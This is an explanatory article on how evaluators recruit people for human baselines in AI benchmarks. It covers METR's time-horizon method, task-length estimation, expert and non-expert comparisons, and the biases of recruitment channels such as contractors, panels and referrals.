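# Recruiting People for Human Baselines in AI Evaluations

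## What a human baseline is and why recruitment affects it

A human baseline is the measured performance of people, called baseliners, on the same tasks that an AI system attempts. Evaluators use it to interpret the system's results. If a model solves 60% of a set of programming problems, for example, it is hard to judge how good the model is without knowing what share working programmers solve. For the comparison to be fair, the people and the system should work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI abilities with human ones, defines these as the same instructions, response format and external tools.

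A baseline usually records how much of the work people get right, how long they take, or both. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, uses the mean score of biologists who had up to five hours for each task. The best-known results based on time come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. These attempts covered 148 of the 169 tasks, and the paper relies on researchers' estimates for the other 21. METR has continued to use this approach. Its November 2026 update still scores difficulty by how long human testers took, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities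 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining.

A baseline can measure how long people take or how well they score, and the two measurements are connected. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR uses, baseliners work towards a target score and the result is the time they take. On RE-Bench, seven harder tasks in machine-learning engineering, baseliners have eight hours to score as high as possible. Kwa and colleagues then took the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the mark a model must reach to count as successful. The definition of success on RE-Bench therefore depends on whom METR hired, and a stronger group would have set a higher mark.

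The baseline also depends on how evaluators summarise the attempts. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, at least two experts attempt each task and the best attempt becomes the expert baseline. The best attempt tends to improve as more people try, but the mean does not, so two evaluators who use the best attempt can get different "expert" baselines from the same pool if they hire different numbers of people.

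### One model against three groups of people

An invented example shows how much the choice of people can change a result. A clinic's script for importing appointment records from an old booking system has started to drop some of them. The task is to repair the script within four hours, and an automatic test checks the repair. A model succeeds in 60% of its runs. The evaluator could have hired any of three groups of ten people.

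| People hired | Successes | Typical time of those who succeed | The model's 60% next to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming students | 3 of 10 | 3 hours | Twice the human rate |
| Professional engineers new to the script | 7 of 10 | 90 minutes | Slightly below |
| Engineers who maintain the script | 10 of 10 | 10 minutes | Well below |

The model is the same in every row. An evaluator who hired the students could write, truthfully, that the model outperforms humans. (With ten people the gap between 60% and 70% is well within chance, so the middle row supports no firm ranking at all.)

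Weaker recruits succeed less often and take longer, so they make the model look better on both measures. Compared with the students, the model has a higher success rate than people on what counts as a "three-hour task", but compared with the maintainers, it has a lower success rate on what counts as a "ten-minute task". Reporting both measures therefore doesn't correct for weak recruits. The gap between the second and third rows is about as large as one METR found, when its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code.

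### Task length

Task length is the time a suitable person needs to complete a task. Evaluators estimate it from baseliners' times or by judgement. When METR has successful attempts, it uses the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the product is 16 and the task length is its cube root, about 2.5 hours. The arithmetic mean would be about 3.7 hours.

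The geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back. It treats ratios evenly, so someone who takes twice as long as the rest and someone who takes half as long cancel out. This suits completion times, which are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a few people taking much longer than the others). Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better than the arithmetic mean. Using it is still a choice, and one of the paper's main authors estimated in a January note for METR (2026) that switching to arithmetic means would change the averages by about 25%.

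Counting only successful attempts probably deserves more attention than using a geometric mean. If the slowest of the three people had given up after six hours, her attempt would be excluded and the task length would fall to the square root of 2, or about 1.4 hours, so her failure would make the task look easier.

Kwa and colleagues knew this but dropped failures because they had too few attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success rises with time, and because many of the failures seemed to have causes that would not apply to a model. Some people lacked the expertise for the task. Others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps out of boredom, and the payment scheme gave them a reason to leave a hard task for one that paid better. Kwa and colleagues accept that dropping failures biases task lengths downwards, most of all on long tasks, where the success rate was often below half. The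 main alternative is survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, which would treat a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. In Filan's podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher said that using failures in this way would need more people per task. Recruiting baseliners who are able to finish the tasks reduces the number of failures to interpret.

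### From task length to the 50% time horizon

METR turns task lengths into a single figure for each model, the 50% time horizon: the task length at which it estimates that the model succeeds half the time. The figure describes the difficulty of the work, in human hours. It does not describe how long the model runs, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Kwa and colleagues obtain it by fitting this equation:

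p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p(success) is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the length of that task, and h is the horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The evaluator knows t for every task and which of the model's attempts succeeded, and finds the h and β that best fit those results.

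When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms are equal and the bracket is zero. Since σ(0) is one half, h is the 50% horizon. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the equation simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon then has a two-in-three chance on a one-hour task and a one-in-three chance on a four-hour task.

These are averages over many tasks, and individual tasks can be far from them. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so human time is evidently an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

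The baseliners' times determine t in the equation. If METR had hired people who took three times as long on every task, every t would triple. The fit would then return an h three times as large with the same β, because the extra log 3 appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. The same model's horizon would rise from two hours to six.

Estimates of growth over time are safer. If every model's horizon triples, the time it takes for horizons to double doesn't change. Forecasts are also much less sensitive to a constant factor in the horizons than to the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, starting from a 2024 model with a 39-minute horizon, halving the horizon would delay a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while halving the growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years.

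Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR rests its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". If the bias is a constant factor, the objection weakens any claim about hours but has little effect on the trend. The factor may not be constant, though, because METR's own employees timed the shortest tasks, those under a minute, while most of the longer tasks have no baselines and rest on estimates. The January note for METR concedes that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. It adds that the lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error tied to task length would have little effect on the doubling time.

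People sometimes fail at tasks of the lengths METR assigns. Kwa and colleagues ran the same calculation on their baseliners and got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because many failures seemed to result from how the baseliners were paid. Even so, a two-hour task is one that took about two hours for the people who finished it, and some of the professionals who tried may not have finished.

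### Ability, knowledge of the field, and context

Descriptions of baseliners use phrases such as "experienced engineer", which combine three properties that a recruiter needs to keep separate. General ability is how well and how quickly someone reasons and learns, whatever the subject. Field knowledge is what a competent practitioner already knows. Context is knowledge of a particular codebase, laboratory or organisation that the task description does not contain, and most outside experts, even very good ones, lack it. Kwa and colleagues illustrate context with the maintainer of a software package who has a bug to fix. She can infer the likely cause from past bugs, knows the code well enough to find the right file, and knows whether her organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

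One person can have any of these without the others. A gifted physicist who rarely programs would bring ability to the clinic's script but little else. A database engineer from another company would also know the field. The clinic's own technician may be an unremarkable programmer and still do better than both, because she remembers that the old system writes its dates in two formats.

METR designs its tasks to need little context, but the other two properties still affect how long people take. After watching recordings of 50 attempts, Kwa and colleagues reported that baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (a routine network configuration task), even though they were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. The researchers also think their baseliners have less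 context for the work than ordinary employees do, which lengthens the tasks, but are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens them. These two effects need not cancel out. METR advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

The properties baseliners should have depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. In the podcast interview, Filan illustrated the difficulty to Rein with two tasks. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take roughly a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation, so it seems odd to call the tasks equally hard. Rein replied that other benchmarks already measure difficulty by how few people can answer, and that METR wants to factor out expertise so that time comes closer to counting the steps a task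 requires. He called this speculative. If that is the aim, though, every baseliner has to know the field beforehand, because the time recorded for someone who had to learn calculus first would include the time spent learning it.

Rein also said that timing random people off the street would tell METR little, because they do not do this work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes nearly the opposite, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The aim is to place AI systems within the whole range of human ability, so the variation METR tries to remove is part of what the evaluator wants to see.

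### The order of the work

Recruitment starts with defining the target population, the group of people whose performance the baseline should represent. The evaluator then looks for candidates through channels such as personal contacts, contracting firms or online platforms, and every channel reaches some kinds of people more easily than others. The evaluator screens candidates either by credentials, such as degrees and job titles, or by performance on a sample of the work. Assigning tasks badly can undo good screening. For example, a capable security specialist who is given a machine-learning task is working outside their field. Some mismatch will remain after these steps, so the evaluator has to estimate how much error it leaves in the results.

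The order of the steps matters because each step can only work with the people the previous one supplied. Even a good screening test cannot select candidates the search never reached. Reporting comes last and has to cover the earlier steps as well as the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, therefore includes disclosing any feature of recruitment likely to have introduced significant sampling bias.

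## Deciding which people the baseline should represent

The target population depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. A firm deciding whether to give routine software repairs to a model needs to know how the model compares with the people who do those repairs now, so scores from expert mathematicians would not help. Evaluators often choose from six groups.

| People measured | Claim their results can support | What they leave open |
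|---|---|---|
| The general public | The model does better than a typical adult | Whether it can do skilled work |
| Skilled generalists (able people from other fields) | The model does better than a clever outsider | Whether it matches people who know the field |
| Working professionals | The model can do tasks that an employer would give a contractor or new hire | How it compares with the best in the profession |
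| Specialists in the exact subject | The model matches people trained in that subject | Whether it would be useful inside a particular organisation |
| Top performers | The model is near the limit of what people have achieved | How it compares with ordinary practitioners |
| People with context on the job | The model can match the person who does this job today | How it would do in another workplace |

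The rows are not a ranking, since the clinic's unremarkable technician belongs in the last one.

Evaluators have tended to choose stronger groups as models improved. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on a test of basic arithmetic problems, because children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60%. The researchers also thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem, so 55% would have been a poor result against slightly older children.

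### Experts and non-experts on the same questions

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is an early example of testing two populations on the same questions. In the original results, as reported in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field, who spent over half an hour on average with unrestricted access to the web, got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

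The outsiders were able and well educated, so most of the gap between 34% and 65% presumably comes from knowledge of the field, and half an hour of searching did little to close it. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, ahead of one highly educated group and far behind the other. A phrase like "PhD-level" would have hidden the difference between the two groups. Models have since improved, and Rein said in September 2025 that they had mostly saturated the benchmark, meaning that they scored about as high as its errors allow.

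Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen because experts tended to get them right and most non-experts got them wrong. Its human baselines need more care because the answers used to choose the questions also supply the human scores. This selection effect pushes the expert score up and the non-expert score down. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which collects published human results, lists 81.2% for the experts on Diamond and 21.9% for the non-experts, who did worse than guessing. It also lists 69.7% for a separate group of PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited. OpenAI's group may have been weaker, but one would expect a lower score from experts whose answers weren't used to choose the questions. A model that scores 75% would beat OpenAI's group but not the original experts.

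### People who would do the work anyway

METR uses working professionals because, as Rein explained in his AXRP interview with Filan, it wants people to be able to translate its results directly into real work. A model's success on one-hour tasks has an obvious practical meaning only if an hour is how long the tasks take someone with reasonable expertise who would plausibly do them.

Filan suggested measuring difficulty by the share of people who succeed. Rein objected that the result would then depend heavily on who attempts the task. Filan replied that the same seemed true of measuring time. Rein wasn't sure, because METR's times come only from successes, which he considers better evidence than failures. But Filan's point still holds, because two people can both succeed and take very different times. METR's own data include a striking example of this.

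### Contractors against maintainers

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (recorded bugs or requests for changes) from one of METR's internal code repositories. The staff who maintain the repository had fixed these issues in the normal course of their work, and METR recorded how long that took. METR then had outside contractors from its baselining work attempt the same issues, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on them.

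Maintainers graded each solution by hand, without an automatic test, as they would a pull request (a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews before merging it). A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework. METR also tried using contractors as graders, but their scores correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers.

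One of the five issues contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the results have six rows.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Slowdown | Highest average score by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16× | 0.875 (o1) |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5× | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | none recorded | – | – | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min, on a slight variant | 1 | 14× | 1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
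| 10 | 20 min | none recorded | – | – | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6× | 0.02 (GPT-4o) |

Issue 1 was a missing folder that made a plotting script crash. The maintainer and the contractor each wrote a fix that scored 1, but the contractor took 16 times as long. On issue 8, a change to a statistical calculation, the contractor spent 113 minutes and the result still needed changes before merging, so the 5.5-fold slowdown is probably an underestimate.

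Kwa and colleagues concluded that the contractors' times fitted the AI results better than the maintainers' times did. Issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files, shows why. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes, yet the models failed in essentially all of about 30 runs. The o1 model had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. With a slope of 1, the horizon equation gives it an 89% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 30% chance on a 93-minute one. It scored zero in all eight of its runs on the issue.

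AI performance fits the contractors' times only loosely, though. On issue 1 and the second part of issue 9, o1 averaged about 0.86, which is close to what you would expect from the maintainers' five minutes and far above the one-in-three chance implied by the contractors' times. The comparison is rough because these are average grades, not success rates. The paper itself describes AI performance as "not inconsistent" with contractor times.

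The models and the contractors also seemed to struggle for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and methods in use, and asked, for example, what DVC was (a program for tracking versions of data). The models had this knowledge but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. The contractors' times may therefore correlate with the models' results here partly by luck, and might not in a repository with tools the contractors knew better.

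Five issues from one repository can't establish a general ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times. The range of 5 to 18 comes from four comparisons with one contractor time each. One comparison used a slightly different task, and another ended in work that wasn't ready to merge. The maintainers' times also look rounded. If issue 1 took seven minutes rather than five, the slowdown would drop from a factor of 16 to under 12. The experiment does show that context can make a very large difference even between competent programmers.

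A ratio may not be the right way to describe the gap. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on each of the four issues, which fits a fixed amount of time spent learning the repository about as well as it fits a multiplier. If the extra time is fixed, it would matter a great deal for a five-minute fix and very little for a job that takes a week.

A second comparison in the same paper also provides some evidence for this. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from open-source projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had contractors attempt six of them. Four had estimates under 15 minutes, which METR converts to a typical time of 3.9 minutes, and the contractors' geometric mean was 33 minutes. The other two had estimates of one to four hours, which METR converts to 120 minutes,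 and the contractors' geometric mean was 132 minutes. The contractors therefore took over eight times as long as estimated on the short issues and about 10% longer on the long ones. However, six issues is a very small sample, and the estimates are not measured times.

If this pattern is real, the choice of population affects the trend in time horizons as well as their level. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every 70 days when they used the SWE-bench estimates, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They think this is partly because the estimates understate how long easy tasks take, which lowers the horizons of the weaker, earlier models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of tasks also differ in other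 ways, so the choice of population can't explain the whole difference in trend.

### The best people

A common objection to METR's choice is that people who can reliably finish a sixteen-hour task are doing research or earning a great deal in finance, and don't take contract work. If so, a long time horizon would show that a model has surpassed the people METR was able to hire, but would be little evidence of how the model compares with the best people.

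This seems right, but it doesn't refute Rein, who wants to know about the people who would ordinarily do the work. METR's belief that its contractors are better than the average engineer doesn't answer the objection either, because the objection isn't about the average engineer. The two sides want different target populations. Anyone who claims that AI has overtaken the best people has to measure the best people, and an attempt to do so in mathematics shows how hard that is.

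FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. To get a human baseline, Epoch held a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. In its announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch invited mathematicians to apply and guaranteed each participant $150. About forty people took part. According to Epoch's account of the results, participants had to show exceptional ability, for instance through a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions.

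The participants worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The prizes for the top three places were $1,000, $800 and $400. Seven of the problems were general and could be attempted by a strong undergraduate. Epoch chose the other sixteen, in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, to suit the experts who were coming.

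The eight teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with a mean of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on FrontierMath, solved 22%, or five problems. The human baseline would change if Epoch counted a problem as solved when any of the teams had solved it, or if it reweighted the results because the contest had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark.

| How the results are combined | The 23 contest problems | Reweighted to the full benchmark |
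|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| Solved by at least one team | about 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini-medium, for comparison | 22% | about 37% |

The average is probably too low for a team of specialists, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. The figure for "at least one team" favors people, because it gives them eight attempts and the model one. The teams must mostly have solved the same problems, since together they solved 35%, whereas eight teams that each had an independent 19% chance on every problem would have solved about 80%. More teams of the same kind would therefore probably have added little, though specialists in the missing subjects might have added more.

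Epoch settled on a baseline of 30–50% for the full benchmark but admitted doubts about the reweighting. Those doubts look serious, because the same adjustment predicts 37% for o4-mini-medium, which scored 19% when Epoch ran it on the full benchmark. Whatever inflates the model's figure may well inflate the human ones too. The time limit, however, lowers the human scores. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone, and Epoch thinks people would do much better with longer.

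The contest also used an older version of FrontierMath, in which a team could lose credit for a correct answer because the answer key was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The changelog lists 135 corrections and 12 removals.

AI systems have since far surpassed the level of the contest. Tier 4 is a harder set of FrontierMath problems that the contest did not include. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier comparison of models, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in one run and eight across two runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the company's newest model. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the model solved the last Tier 4 problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch now considers the set saturated.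 OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, which would normally be a reason for caution, but a score of 98% means the model also solved nearly all of the problems Epoch withheld.

Beyond this level, the usual kind of human baseline stops making sense. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026, so human performance is zero by construction. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other systems scored zero. That 3% doesn't put the model below any group of people, because the comparison is with everyone who has ever tried the problems.

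### Tiers of human expertise

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to put all these populations on one scale. It started from the "Rosetta Stone", a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The method estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The lab then added groups of people as if they were models, using published human scores.

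Average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, was level with the domain experts. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab drew a line through the leading models' scores and estimated that AI passed average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025, and that it would reach top performers around October 2027. The strongest model in its data was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the comparison predates the recent FrontierMath results.

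One commenter objected that the claims can't be true in any ordinary sense, because average humans and domain experts still have jobs. The lab replied that it meant accuracy on closed-ended technical questions, and that it had already said such scores don't show a model can replace an expert at work. The tiers therefore describe who took certain tests, and those tests contain little of the context that made METR's maintainers so fast.

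The order of the tiers also depends on which benchmarks the lab kept. When it used all 38, average humans came out above domain experts, because the average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people and were hard for AI for a long time, while the better-qualified groups had taken hard scientific tests. The lab removed eight benchmarks to restore a sensible order. That is defensible for a scale of technical skill, but the scale then can't be used as evidence that the tiers fall in that order.

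Most tiers rest on two to four scores from unrelated studies, and some of these are odd. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the skilled generalists' result comes from one computer science PhD student, and the top performers' result comes from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is an estimate from the paper that introduced the test. The tier for committees of domain experts, at 2.97, rests on two scores. The first is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, which is not obviously a measure of how well they perform. The second is the 35% from Epoch's contest, where about half the members of most teams were undergraduates.

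## Finding candidates through contractors, networks and platforms

Most of the populations evaluators care about, such as working software engineers, have no complete register from which to draw names at random. Evaluators instead rely on six common channels. The costs and speeds below are rough, apart from METR's hourly rate.

| Channel | Whom it reaches | Cost and speed | How the evaluator knows who they are | Likely bias |
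|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts and referrals | Colleagues, and people they recommend | Ordinary pay; days | Someone vouches for them | Recruits resemble the evaluator |
| Open advertisement | Anyone who sees it and has spare hours | $100 an hour at METR; weeks | Application and a sample of work | Readers of certain sites; people with no better-paid use of their time |
| Freelance marketplace | People who already sell their work online | Negotiated rate plus a fee; days | Record of past jobs on the site | Few people with full-time jobs |
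| Survey panel | A huge number of people, few of them specialists | Modest pay plus a fee; hours or days | Mostly what people say about themselves | False or exaggerated claims of skill |
| Commercial supplier | Qualified experts on the supplier's books | The supplier's price; days or weeks | The supplier checks their credentials | Depends on where and how the supplier looks |
| The evaluator's own staff | A handful of people | Salaries; immediate | They already work there | They know the project and one another |

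Software engineering researchers had trouble finding participants long before AI evaluators did. *Under the Bridge* (2023), a paper on recruiting developers, reports that the field has historically relied mainly on convenience sampling, recruiting whoever is easiest to reach, and that many participants come from a few companies.

### METR's advertisement for contractors

METR looked for some of its baseliners through an open advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, on a New Zealand job board for effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, and many of its members worry about AI risk. METR offered remote, part-time contract work to people anywhere in the world, at $100 an hour plus bonuses. Contractors could choose their own hours, but METR expected them to work at least 16 hours before the end of January. It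 also paid applicants to complete an assessment task, which it expected to take 15 minutes to 8 hours.

METR said it had recently raised the pay, which suggests that the earlier rate hadn't attracted enough suitable people. Even a modest baseline is expensive at these rates. The 2,529 hours of human attempts behind METR's time horizons would cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour, before bonuses. Nearly all of those hours were spent on the longer tasks, where Kwa and colleagues count 286 successful attempts, so each success would cost almost $900. METR will have paid a different amount, if only because the rate changed.

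METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that these professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and that the software engineers had more than the other two groups. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

The universities are a little surprising, because METR told applicants that they didn't need credentials if they could do well on a sample task. Perhaps graduates of these universities did better on the task, or perhaps they were more likely to see the advertisement, which seems plausible because it circulated among effective altruists. An evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the final pool alone. To find out, they would have to record the same details for every applicant and compare the applicants with those who passed.

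The terms probably also kept some people away. At $100 an hour, a full working year of about 2,000 hours pays $200,000, which is a lot for most programmers but less than the most sought-after machine-learning researchers earn. Many employers also restrict outside work. Both points support the objection that the best people don't take contract work.

### Freelance marketplaces and survey panels

On a freelance marketplace such as Upwork, the evaluator can see how earlier clients rated a candidate. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Upwork's staff built from past jobs on the site, used only freelancers with a job satisfaction score of 100% and a "top rated" badge or better. These freelancers wrote marking criteria and graded the work of AI systems rather than serving as baseliners, but an evaluator could choose baseliners in the same way.

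Together they had earned over $1 million on Upwork and logged 96,000 hours. If the total was close to $1 million, they averaged a little over $10 an hour, roughly a tenth of METR's rate. Their fields ranged from data entry to engineering, and the engineers presumably charge more. An evaluator offering METR's rate on Upwork could probably choose from many applicants.

I would be wary of the perfect satisfaction score, though.

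A freelancer can keep a high score by taking only jobs that are sure to go well, but a baseliner has to attempt hard tasks and sometimes fail. Newcomers to the site, and engineers with full-time jobs who have never freelanced, have no score.

Survey panels are far larger. *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023) reports that Prolific had more than 150,000 participants and Amazon's Mechanical Turk more than 250,000, most of them in the United States. In *Recruiting Software Engineers on Prolific*, Russo (2022) prefers such platforms to mailing lists, where people select themselves. He argues that on the platforms researchers can specify exactly whom they want, pay a fair hourly rate and collect data quickly.

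But the specification is only as reliable as the information behind it, and Prolific doesn't verify or assess the skills people claim, according to *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024). The paper also reports that some researchers failed to find qualified people on Prolific, while others did relatively well on Upwork.

People on a panel have a reason to exaggerate their skills, because claiming more of them makes them eligible for more paid studies. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) describes a search for people who could program in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. The researchers received 680 responses, found 55 qualified people, and ended up with 10 participants. At that rate, an evaluator who wanted 30 baseliners would need about 2,000 responses, even for a skill as common as Node.js.

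### Comparing recruits from different channels

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked American workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. They recruited 1,060 people from Prolific, 184 from Upwork and 434 by what they call word of mouth, which meant sending the survey to LinkedIn users and handing out flyers. They then dropped occupations with fewer than ten participants, which left 1,500 of the 1,678 people.

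Recruiting through several channels should make a pool less dependent on the quirks of any one channel, although Prolific still supplied 63% of this pool. The final group was spread across sectors much like the US workforce but was younger. Shao and colleagues can't tell how many of the 1,500 came from each channel because, to protect privacy, they didn't link personal details to answers. An evaluator can keep this information by storing a channel code, but no name, with each result.

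In *Recruiting Participants With Programming Skills*, Tahaei and Vaniea compared recruitment channels by asking 613 people the same questions about programming skill and attitudes to security and privacy. The participants came from four platforms (Appen, Clickworker, Mechanical Turk and Prolific) and a mailing list of computer science students. An evaluator could run a small version of this comparison by giving the same short task to a few people from each channel before choosing where to hire.

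### Commercial suppliers

Some companies keep lists of experts whom they supply to AI developers and evaluators. *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of professional tasks, recruited experts through the Xpert Data Platform. About 61% were affiliated with leading Chinese research institutions or elite specialised universities, and more than 200 others came from well-known institutions abroad. The group held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. All the experts had at least three years of practical experience, and they sat an exam and did a trial task before starting.

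An evaluator would need a long time to assemble such an impressive group through personal contacts, and here it came from one source. But a baseline for American legal work would require different lawyers.

Searching a large database introduces a less visible bias. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes a search for machine-learning researchers among 3 million consultants. The first filter keeps profiles with phrases such as "machine learning" or "deep learning". An optional second filter searches for terms including "research scientist", "interpretability" and "mats scholar", a reference to a training programme for AI safety researchers. Another optional filter removes any profile with words such as "certificate", "customer", "management" or "leader".

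These exclusions presumably remove many managers and salespeople. But because the search selects people partly by how they describe themselves, it would also remove an excellent engineer who called herself a team leader and keep a weaker one with a more academic profile.

### Using the evaluator's own staff

METR used its own employees for tasks that last seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, mainly because its usual set-up for contractors adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement. That delay doesn't matter for a four-hour task but would make the measurement useless for a two-second one. METR built a separate web application for the short tasks and had employees with relevant expertise use it.

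The employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%), compared with 51% of the 558 attempts on longer tasks. Most of this gap must come from the tasks themselves. But Kwa and colleagues also removed the short tasks that more than one person failed, which cut the set from 71 to 66 and left only tasks that METR's staff find easy.

Using employees for the shortest tasks and contractors for longer ones could distort the trend in time horizons. Suppose that METR's employees are 1.5 times as fast as its contractors would be on the shortest tasks. With contractors' times, the horizon of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would rise from 2 seconds to 3, while that of o3, a 2025 model, would stay at about 110 minutes. Growth between the two would fall from 11.7 doublings to 11.1, and the doubling time would be about 5% longer, which is small compared with the uncertainty of roughly 19% that the paper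 reports.

### How a referral sample grows

Network sampling starts with people the evaluator already knows. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of 18 machine-learning engineers, at first recruited through the professional networks of its faculty researchers. In the next round, the researchers looked outside those networks, particularly at smaller companies, and checked people's backgrounds on LinkedIn, professional websites and online portfolios.

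Without that kind of effort, a sample can overrepresent the researchers' own institution. Shao and colleagues also recruited 52 AI experts by word of mouth to judge what AI systems could do. Fourteen of them, including five of the six postdocs, were at Stanford, where the researchers work.

The first contacts suggest a first wave of people, who suggest a second, and so on. *Model Compression in Practice* (2023) started with colleagues who were experts in making machine-learning models efficient, and continued until participants were repeating known advice and suggesting only people already in the study. Stopping there is sensible when the aim is to collect practical knowledge, but the referrals have exhausted only one network and will have missed any expert whom nobody in it knows.

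People tend to know and recommend others like themselves. Suppose half of a population of engineers attended top universities. These graduates have 20 professional contacts each and make 80% of their referrals to fellow graduates of top universities. The other engineers have 10 contacts each and make 40% of their referrals to top-university graduates. If everyone refers the same number of people, the share of top-university graduates in each wave depends on which engineers the evaluator recruited first.

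| Stage | Starting only with top-university graduates | Starting only with the others |
|---|---|---|
| First contacts | 100% | 0% |
| First wave | 80% | 40% |
| Second wave | 72% | 56% |
| Third wave | 69% | 62% |
| After many waves | 67% | 67% |

After one wave of referrals, the two samples are very different. After three they are fairly similar, because each wave weakens the influence of the first contacts. But the samples settle at 67% graduates, when the true share is 50%, because graduates have twice as many contacts and so twice as many people who might refer them.

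### Correcting for the number of contacts

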